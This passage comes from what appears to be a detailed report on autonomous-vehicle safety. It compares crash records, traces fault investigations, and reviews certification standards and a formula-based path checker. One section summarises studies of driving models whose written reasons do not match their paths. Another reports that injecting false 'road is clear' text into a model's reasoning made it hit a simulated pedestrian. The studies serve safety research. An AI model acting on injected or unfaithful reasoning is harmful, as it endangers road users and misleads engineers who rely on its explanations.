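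Waymo has only now driven about the minimum distance in that calculation, and it does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. At its spring pace, Waymo covers another 275 million miles in about 70 weeks, which is longer than most companies would leave their driving software unchanged. Tesla would need nine and a half years at the pace of its best week up to mid-October, though its fleet is growing so fast that this estimate will soon be out of date.

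### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla has far more data on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version its customers use while remaining responsible for the car. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the software on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. This would make supervised driving eight times as safe, but Tesla and the government count crashes differently, and the average American drives an older car.

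Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard on supervised driving, makes a better comparison because its baseline is people driving Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic braking. Major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent with the software on, depending on the type of road. That reduction is substantial but smaller than the 88 per cent an eightfold difference would require. Much of the headline advantage therefore seems to come from the car, its owners and the way people count crashes.

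Even the better comparison doesn't measure the network alone, because drivers choose when to switch the software on and can take over when it makes a mistake. Supervision could also reduce safety, since IIHS warns that monotony tires drivers and that many trust such systems too much. The dashboard also lists 793,000 test miles in Europe with no collisions "due to" the software's performance. By the rule above, the upper bound is 3.8 collisions per million miles, counting only those that Tesla attributes to its own system.

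### Why the records don't settle the question of architecture

Even if Tesla's driverless cars turn out to have twice Waymo's injury rate, the cause might be the sensors rather than the single network. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, while Tesla's rely on cameras. If a Tesla failed to see a pedestrian on a dark road, nobody could tell from the crash count whether a readable object list would have helped. Elluswamy drew a similarly unsupported conclusion about the sensors when he cited the 380,000 miles as proof that cameras are enough.

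Waymo's cars have lidar, but Electrek noticed in the IIHS results that a larger share of their crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark. This may be because robotaxis drive more at night than ordinary drivers do. Waymo can't adjust for that difference because its figures for human mileage are annual averages.

The two companies' cars also drive on different roads. Waymo's keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, analysts told Quartz. Tesla's service has often covered only outlying areas, according to The Standard, and for a time stopped at 11 p.m. in Austin. In Waymo's comparisons, the injury rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a difference of that size between two fleets could come entirely from where they drive. Austin is the best place for a fair comparison because both companies drive hundreds of thousands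 of miles a week there, but the comparison would still have to match the streets and the hours.

People also help operate driverless cars. Waymo's remote staff give the car information when it signals for help, whereas Tesla's can drive the car themselves. Samaa TV describes a crash in July 2025 in which the automated system failed to move off and a remote operator took control, then drove the car onto a kerb and into a metal fence. That crash counts against Tesla's robotaxis even though a person was driving. Loynds reports that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is bound to be true because trips that end safely don't produce crash reports.

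Reporting practices make the two records harder to compare. Tesla used to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information, and IIHS needs those descriptions to judge severity. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. Tesla has since started a weekly robotaxi safety report that includes mileage.

Waymo's 271 million miles also combine every software version since 2020, so they may cover more than one of the four designs described at the start. More than 50 million of those miles come from the second quarter of 2026, which gives recent versions a lot of weight, but Waymo doesn't publish crash rates by version.

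Waymo's record shows that a car with a readable structure, which computes explicit objects and checks each path before following it, can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. Whether that structure contributes to the record is unknown, because Waymo hasn't published road results for the same car without it. Tesla's record doesn't yet show whether a single network is safer or less safe than Waymo's design.

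Even a controlled experiment would take a long time. Imagine a company that runs two designs in identical cars on the same streets, with injury crash rates of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each fleet would need to drive about

$$m \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

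miles. If one design matched Waymo's current 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other had half as many, each fleet would need about 70 million miles. If the second design were only 20 per cent better, each would need about 530 million, which is more than two and a half years of driving at the pace of Waymo's whole fleet in spring 2026.

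## When a car makes a mistake, can engineers find and fix the cause?

Comparing two designs by their crash rates can take years, but engineers have to respond to a single dangerous manoeuvre within days or weeks. Suppose the car at the junction turns left just as the pedestrian steps off the kerb. Engineers need to locate the fault, explain it, repair it, and confirm that the repair hasn't broken anything else. How they do this depends on the car's design.

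| Step | Modular pipeline | Hybrid with a bypass channel | Pure end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | Find the first wrong output in the log | Check the readable outputs, which the planner may not have used | Vary the input and record what changes the steering |
| Explain | Inspect the rule or model behind the wrong output | Combine the readable outputs with experiments on the network | Infer a cause from experiments |
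| Repair | Change a rule or retrain one part | Retrain the parts together, or add a limit to the checker | Change the training data or rewards and retrain the network |
| Confirm | Retest the part, then the whole car | Retest the whole car | Retest the whole car |

Readable outputs mostly help engineers locate and explain a fault. Confirming that a repair works is hard with any design, because even in a pipeline, changing one part alters what the later parts receive.

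### Uber and Cruise: readable logs after a crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car ran a modular pipeline and logged its outputs, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct the seconds before the crash in detail. According to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched her classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other".

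According to *Blind Spot*, the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it changed her label, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object and missed that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary obstacle. At 1.2 seconds, it identified a bicycle crossing in front of the car, but by then it was too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

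The log shows that the sensors detected Herzberg, and it points to two design errors in the software. The tracker discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, and the prediction software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. An engineer can correct errors this specific. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and predicted her path. That is good evidence that the repair works in this scene, but not that it works in others. Uber's engineers wrote the design and could have found both errors before the crash, but a readable design only helps if someone examines it with the right situation in mind.

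On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the root cause. Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*: the software lost track of the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

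Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, so the rule was reasonable but its inputs were wrong. Engineers could improve the inputs or make the rule more cautious when the inputs are doubtful. That November, Cruise recalled the software to keep cars stationary after such a crash. But California had already suspended its driverless permits, partly because, the regulator said, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, so the repair was never properly tested on the road. Outsiders learned the cause only because Cruise released the technical review, and Koopman (2024) had to base a safety analysis on a redacted version.

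### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a better test of whether a clear explanation leads to a lasting fix, because its cars stayed on the road afterwards. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading passengers. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove past while its stop arm was still out.

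NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for why its cars sometimes stopped waiting for a school bus and drove on. An existing feature moved a car out of the way when it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. In a release dated 20 August, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the school bus, which triggered the feature.

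The explanation uses concepts people can follow: a prediction, a priority and a decision to proceed. Waymo doesn't say how its engineers found the cause, so we can't tell how much the readable structure helped. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company began sending a correction to its cars on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

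The fault was a regression, meaning that a change intended to improve one thing made another worse. The priority-vehicle feature had caused no known problems of this kind before Waymo changed the predictions it relied on. Interfaces make such interactions easier to trace afterwards, but they didn't prevent this one.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have happened during the rollout, but Community Impact (2025) describes another after Waymo had told the district that the problem was fixed. Waymo said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, and refused the district's request to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school. Education Week (2026) reports that the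 district had documented 23 incidents by late January and that violations continued after the recall.

One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

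Waymo may therefore have repaired the fault it described and still had cars passing school buses. Incidents that look the same to a regulator or a parent can have different causes, and engineers have to find each one. The message log made it easy to trace this incident to an assistant's wrong answer, which correcting the car's predictions couldn't have prevented. Better training for assistants might have prevented it, as might a rule that the car must wait for the stop arm to retract whatever the assistant replies.

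### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. After its cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, restricted the service. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections, and gradually resumed them from late July.

The repair lasted just over three months, until 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

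On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had again paused freeway rides in all its markets. Its cars still carried passengers on surface streets, and it continued freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because workers and equipment are present in these zones. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the agency said the incursions had continued despite the earlier corrections, and it will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that a new repair works.

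Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published the cause. The car's perception system may have missed the cones, its map may have shown an open lane, or its planner may have routed the car into the closure even though the closure had been detected. Each fault needs a different repair. Waymo's design produces explicit representations of objects and road elements, so its engineers should be able to tell these faults apart. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared, repeatable fault, and those are usually easier to investigate than rare ones.

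The first correction evidently didn't cover every kind of closure, possibly because construction crews arrange cones, barriers and trucks differently each time. A repair can therefore work on every recording from May and still fail in November. The validation layer didn't stop the cars either. It may not have recognised the closures, or it may have had no rule against entering an empty, closed lane. We don't know how many construction zones Waymo's cars handled correctly between July and November, so the correction could have made incursions much rarer without preventing all of them.

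This record counts against the idea that a readable system is easy to repair. In both Waymo cases, the company changed its software within weeks or months, but the same kind of violation came back. The record is still compatible with a low overall crash rate, such as the one in the previous section.

### Repair by retraining

A pure end-to-end network has no prediction rule or priority setting to correct. To stop the car from turning in front of the pedestrian, engineers collect recordings of similar turns in which the driver waited, or simulate variations, and retrain the network. With reinforcement learning, they can also raise the penalty for setting off too early.

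Retraining has an advantage over rules because a network can learn from human drivers to brake for jaywalkers even if its engineers didn't plan for them, as Uber's didn't. But retraining adjusts numbers that also control the rest of the driving, so a car that has learned to wait for people at the kerb may start waiting for people at bus stops.

An improvement in the average score can hide such regressions. In an invented example, the old network passes 99,000 of 100,000 test scenes. Retraining fixes 300 of the 1,000 failures but breaks 198 scenes that used to pass, or 0.2 per cent of them. The pass rate still rises from 99.0 to 99.1 per cent. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions scene by scene, which they can do only for scenes in the test set.

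Developers of end-to-end systems try to speed up this cycle. At the Japanese summit in September 2026, Turing said it builds and tests more than 200 models a month, according to Nikkei Business. Momenta has automated tools for testing new versions in simulation. Aumovio's test drivers can describe odd behaviour aloud, and the car immediately sends the tagged recording to the company's servers. These tools help engineers find examples and try repairs faster, but they don't show why the car misbehaved.

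NHTSA's public records describe some of Tesla's repairs, but seldom how Tesla made them. In January 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a feature let them roll slowly through some all-way stops. Tesla disabled the feature, which was possible because the software still relied heavily on hand-written rules. A network trained on recordings of human drivers may have learned to roll through stop signs from those recordings, in which case engineers would have no separate feature to disable.

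In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add alerts meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. The update did not change how Autopilot drove. Four months later, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, then in about 2.9 million cars, for running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Several of the red-light incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. In its notice, the agency wrote that Tesla had since addressed the problem there, but it didn't explain how. If Tesla retrained the network on similar junctions, the fix might also work elsewhere, but a change to Joppa's map data would help only there.

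### Automated critics

Engineers have to find a mistake before they can fix it, and fleets now drive far too many miles for people to review. Waymo uses an automated system called the Critic to examine millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles for unsafe or illegal driving, rough braking and awkward turns. Engineers then concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo wants the Critic to be a separate model so that the driving software doesn't evaluate its own driving.

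A critic like this works with any of the four designs, since it evaluates what the car did. It also helps developers confirm a repair, because they can run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenes and have the critic flag those where the new version drives worse. But it will miss mistakes it hasn't been trained to recognise. Like the validation layer, it may also miss a construction closure that the car's description of the scene leaves out. Waymo hasn't published how many violations its Critic misses, or whether it flagged the school-bus and construction incidents before the authorities did.

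### Do driving models follow the reasons they write?

Some end-to-end models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, write a short reason before they plan a path. If the reason is faithful, engineers can read why the car turned and look for the error, which makes up for much of what they lose without an object list. Since 2025, several studies have tested whether these reasons are faithful, often by applying a version of the editing test to the text.

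Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same model on about 50,000 driving samples, removing different information each time. The version that wrote its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100 in closed loop over three seconds. A version without reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor cameras scored 92.5. When the reasoning version lost access to the car's speed, past path and route, its score fell to 79.2. When the decision in its text was replaced with one from another scene, it still scored 92.2. The model had learned the same shortcut as the blind planners on nuScenes, and its reasoning had little effect on its driving.

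Newer models are less uniform. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text of four models while keeping the camera images the same. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

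Here $a$ is the planned path under each version of the text, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For another model, AutoVLA, the figure never exceeded about 10 per cent, but deleting the text altogether moved the path 19 to 26 per cent as much. AutoVLA's path evidently depends much more on having some text in that position than on what the text means.

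In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION, another model that reasons in text. In a simulator, ORION's stated intention to speed up or slow down usually matched what it did. The researchers then inserted text that made it brake, which shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. An engineer who read ORION's text and watched it drive would wrongly conclude that the text explained the driving.

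| Model | Does the path match the text? | Does changing the text's meaning change the path? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Usually, for speed | Hardly |
| AutoVLA | In 187 of 202 scenes, for left or right | Slightly |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | In 71 of 155 scenes, for left or right | Yes, but less than the camera images do |

Alpamayo's 71 out of 155 is worse than chance, but the measurement probably exaggerates the problem. Manalu and colleagues counted a path as going left if it ended to the left of the car's initial heading, so a car that moved left within its lane on a right-hand bend would count as going right. AutoVLA's stated manoeuvres seem to be larger, which makes their direction easier to judge.

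Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided this problem in *Drive the Thoughts* by having people judge 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the cameras didn't support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. The path didn't follow the reason in 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasons. An engineer could trust both the reason and its link to the path in only 74 of the 150 pairs. Yu and colleagues chose varied scenes, so the proportion could be higher in ordinary driving. The model's reasons for keeping its lane were reliable 61 times out of 75, compared with 16 out of 42 for changing lanes.

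A stronger link between text and driving also means that an error in the text can cause a crash. In a simulator, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted false text into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, stating that the road was clear and it should accelerate. It hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it wrote its own text. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false text had no effect. The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely on the text more than it would on a real road. ORION is safer from such errors because the meaning of its text has little effect on its driving.

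Training can strengthen or weaken the link between a model's written reasons and the path it plans. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving did not indicate better explanations. They then trained a critic to reward reasons that fitted the scene and led logically to the path. This raised their faithfulness score by 18 per cent over training on path error alone, with similar driving performance. But the score measures consistency, and they point out that a model can write a consistent reason while computing its path in some other way. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that a faster model may keep the driving gains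 from training on written reasons without keeping the reasons faithful.

Even an unfaithful reason can be a useful warning. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 27 per cent of the paths that contradicted a reliable reason were unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of those that followed one. They built a monitor that measures each path relative to the lane and flags contradictions while the car is driving. It flagged most of the unsafe contradictions but also raised many false alarms. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their stated reasons, so checking for contradictions can't catch them.

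## Can a learned end-to-end driver be certified as safe?

In certification, an authority or independent assessor examines the evidence that a vehicle is safe, usually before it goes on sale. The methods were developed for parts such as airbags and brakes, where designers can write down beforehand what each component should do.

### From requirement to test

An airbag, for example, must not fire unless there is a crash. Engineers turn that goal into requirements for the crash sensor, the controller and each unit of the controller's code. They then write tests for every requirement and record how the requirements, code and tests are linked. An assessor can trace the requirement on false firing to the code that implements it and the tests that exercised that code, or start from a line of code and check which requirement justifies it.

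A modular driving pipeline partly allows a safety requirement to be traced to individual components. For example, the requirement that the car must not turn into a pedestrian stepping off the kerb becomes a maximum miss rate for the detector, a minimum accuracy for the forecasts and a minimum distance for the planner. The requirement is harder to trace inside the detector, which is normally a learned network too, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. But the assessor can still test the detector's defined output against labelled images.

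A pure end-to-end network has no component whose job is to detect pedestrians, so the trace stops almost immediately. Agarwal makes this point for GM, arguing that the lack of clear component boundaries complicates systematic testing. Branch coverage, a standard measure of test quality, doesn't help either. Assessors of ordinary software check that the tests have executed every branch of the code, since an untested branch may contain an error. But a network runs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road could bring coverage close to 100 per cent.

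Retraining also makes an end-to-end driver harder to certify, because the earlier tests were run on a network the car no longer uses. In a pipeline, test results for the unchanged parts keep some of their value.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Developers grade each hazard from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Grade D brings the strictest requirements for design, coding and testing. The standard is written for software that engineers can divide into units and test against a written design. It therefore comes closer than the other main standards to requiring modules, though it doesn't require them to exchange anything a person could read.

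A network can misjudge a scene even when every chip and line of code works as designed. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022, covers such cases. Developers look for situations that could make the system behave dangerously, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and test until they can argue that the remaining risk, including from situations they haven't thought of, is acceptable. Much of their evidence concerns the behaviour of the whole car.

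ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements on the learned element, which may be one detector or something much larger, and on its data. A developer would therefore have to show that the training recordings cover pedestrians at night, in the rain and in wheelchairs.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the topics the argument must address and lets the developer choose the technology and test methods. BSI's *Safety for automated driving systems* describes a newer ISO document that gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring after launch for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

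None of the four main standards requires readable modules. Under ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, the developer of a single network can rely largely on evidence about the whole system. ISO 26262 is harder for a single network to meet, but it lets developers split a grade D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, so that one meets the full requirement and the other meets only ordinary quality standards. A developer could therefore put a small checker through the strict process and leave the large network outside it.

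HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security* (2023) explains that a safety case report for an automated vehicle needs evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the company's safety management, along with an argument that this evidence is enough to support the safety claim. For the left turn, a pipeline's developer could combine the detector's measured miss rate with the planner's response to detected pedestrians. A pure network's developer would have to run thousands of simulated and real turns and argue that they resemble the turns the car will make in use. Both arguments depend on realistic tests, but the pipeline's developer can also compare the component results with the whole-car results and investigate any disagreement.

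### What the law requires

| Regime | What it covers | What the developer has to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | Permitted behaviour, driver monitoring, suitable design | In force |
| Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law | New technology that conflicts with existing rules | Safety at least equivalent to those rules | In force; EU vote on Tesla due on 15 December |
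| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving from Level 3 | Safety case, audited safety management, credible tests, monitoring | Not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Safety management, a safety concept for relevant scenarios, test results | In force |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles | Safe and legal driving, to the standard of careful and competent people | Full scheme planned for 2027 |
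| China's GB 44721 | Levels 3 and 4 | Requirements based on the UN draft, with more detail | New models from July 2027 |
| US federal law | All vehicles | Compliance with equipment standards; crash reports | In force; no approval of driving software |

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and a global technical regulation is for countries with other systems, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both apply to features that can perform the entire driving task within set conditions, starting at Level 3. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human and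 pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also prove that their simulations are credible, record safety data in the car and report on performance after launch.

The draft UN regulation on automated driving does not set a fixed driving test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance metric, and Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026) calls the approach technology-neutral. A pure end-to-end network can in principle qualify, but an assessor has to judge whether its safety case is convincing.

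The notification that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too optimistic for this regulation. For the global technical regulation, each country first has to incorporate the text into its own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

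Governments are already discussing whether end-to-end systems need special treatment. In October, Japan proposed a three-step review that could lead to requirements specific to them, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Readable outputs would help investigators find that cause, as the Uber and Cruise investigations showed. The same month, the Netherlands proposed that authorities instead audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and software changes. This would avoid the need for special AI tests and a new approval for every updated model, which would suit developers who frequently retrain one large network.

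*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles. Under it, authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios and hazards, and examine the test results, especially those from simulation.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally, and ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. China published its mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2028 as the date from which all models must comply. A Level 3 car must bring itself to a state of minimum risk if its driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a Chinese delegate said the national rules build on the UN draft with more detailed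 provisions.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but don't test driving ability. A company needs an exemption only if a vehicle doesn't meet those standards, for example because it has no brake pedal. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the legal grounds for an exemption, such as an overall level of safety at least equal to that of ordinary vehicles. NHTSA can now revise the operating conditions of an exemption as the software changes, and it has started work on performance requirements for automated driving. Until those requirements exist, a developer with a conventional vehicle doesn't have to submit a safety case to the federal government, whatever architecture the driving system uses. States such as California require their own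 permits.

### Tesla's approval in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised system on 10 April 2026. This is the most informative test of how regulators treat a single network. UN Regulation 171 already covered driver assistance, but Tesla needed exemptions from it. On its dashboard for regulators, Tesla argues that its network is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it plans a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation.

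The five exemptions Tesla requested concern how the car drives, so a modular pipeline that drove the same way would need them too. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself, on highways and on other roads, without reminding the driver to hold the wheel. The other three concern starting manoeuvres when the driver seems distracted, cornering forces, and driving faster than the detected speed limit. RDW points out that Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways, also has an approval through Article 39.

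Regulation 171 contains provisions that could disadvantage an opaque network. Some requirements are hard to verify from the system's performance. For these, the text on EUR-Lex uses the phrase "shall be designed to", and assessors examine the design instead, for example by analysing the system's control strategies. A network has no separate control strategy for an assessor to read. RDW evidently found enough other evidence, but its public explanation doesn't cover how it handled these provisions.

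RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. The authority spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, made more than 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW used recent Teslas that comply with European rules and don't have the system for comparison. It now requires monthly reports on the system instead of the usual annual ones.

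This evidence concerns the behaviour of the car and its driver, and RDW mentions no inspection of the network's internal reasoning. RDW considers the system at least as safe as other driver assistance because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly, so the approval doesn't establish that the network would be safe without supervision.

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons separate types of road but can't adjust for weather, time of day, congestion or the difficulty of each situation, all of which may affect when drivers switch the system on. It partly addressed this with over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. The system passed more than 99 per cent of the tests overall and 98.9 per cent of the 6,974 on roundabouts. About 77 roundabout tests therefore failed, though Tesla reports no safety-critical event in any test.

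Others remain less convinced than RDW. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found the safety evidence weaker than Tesla claims. The road-safety group ETSC asked in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* whether RDW had tested the system in other member states, and how it knew the system was equally safe on their roads. The Finnish agency Traficom (2026) decided to assess the system for Finnish conditions.

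The EU-wide decision is due on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population, and France said on 4 December it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Twelve states have recognised the Dutch approval, but Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, writes that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the vote fails.

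To win support, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring, cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, and dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. Drivers must also now hold the wheel above 130 kilometres per hour. None of these changes makes the network easier to interpret. Tesla has got approval for supervised driving with a single network, but Mobileye's claim that modular designs fit regulation more naturally may still prove true for driverless cars, where nobody can take over.

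### Checking each path with a formula

If a separate checker, such as those Waymo and GM use, reliably stops every dangerous path, the safety case needs much less evidence about the network that proposes the paths. The checker can be small and use written rules that engineers can trace and test with conventional methods.

The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car starts from a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. The minimum safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car takes:

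$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $b$ is its braking rate, and $B$ is the front car's maximum braking rate.

Suppose the automated car travels at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. Its response time is 0.5 seconds, it may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and it then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². During the response time, the automated car covers $10 + 0.375 \approx 10.4$ metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs $21.5^2/8 \approx 57.8$ metres to stop. The car ahead stops in $15^2/16 \approx 14.1$ metres. The minimum gap is therefore $10.4 + 57.8 - 14.1 \approx 54$ metres.

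Many times a second, the checker would measure the position and speed of each nearby object with its own sensors, work out the minimum safe gap for each, and compare it with the gap the proposed path would leave. If every gap was large enough, the checker would send the path to the controls unchanged. If the gap to the car ahead would fall below 54 metres, it would replace the path with braking at 4 m/s² or more until the gap was safe again. As long as the measurements are accurate and the assumptions hold, the automated car can't run into the car ahead, even if the network plans badly.

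People have to choose the formula's assumptions. Assuming that the automated car can always brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 would cut the minimum gap from 54 metres to about 25. Cautious assumptions make the car slow and leave room for other drivers to cut in, while less cautious ones are valid only with dry roads and good tyres. A regulator can examine these choices because they are explicit in the formula, which is difficult with preferences that a network has learned from recordings.

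Other road users can also break the assumptions. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry, it may stop almost instantly. The automated car still needs about 68 metres to stop, so a 54-metre gap is too short.

### What the checker cannot detect

The rule tests only the objects that the checker's perception reports. If $L$ is the list of reported objects and $d_i$ the predicted gap to object $i$, then

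$$\text{the path passes} \iff d_i \ge d_{\min,i}\ \text{ for every } i \in L$$

If the pedestrian at the kerb is missing from $L$, there is no gap to test, so a path straight through the pedestrian passes the check. If $L$ is empty, every path passes. The mathematics is still correct, but its guarantee covers only the scene that $L$ describes, which may differ from the real one.

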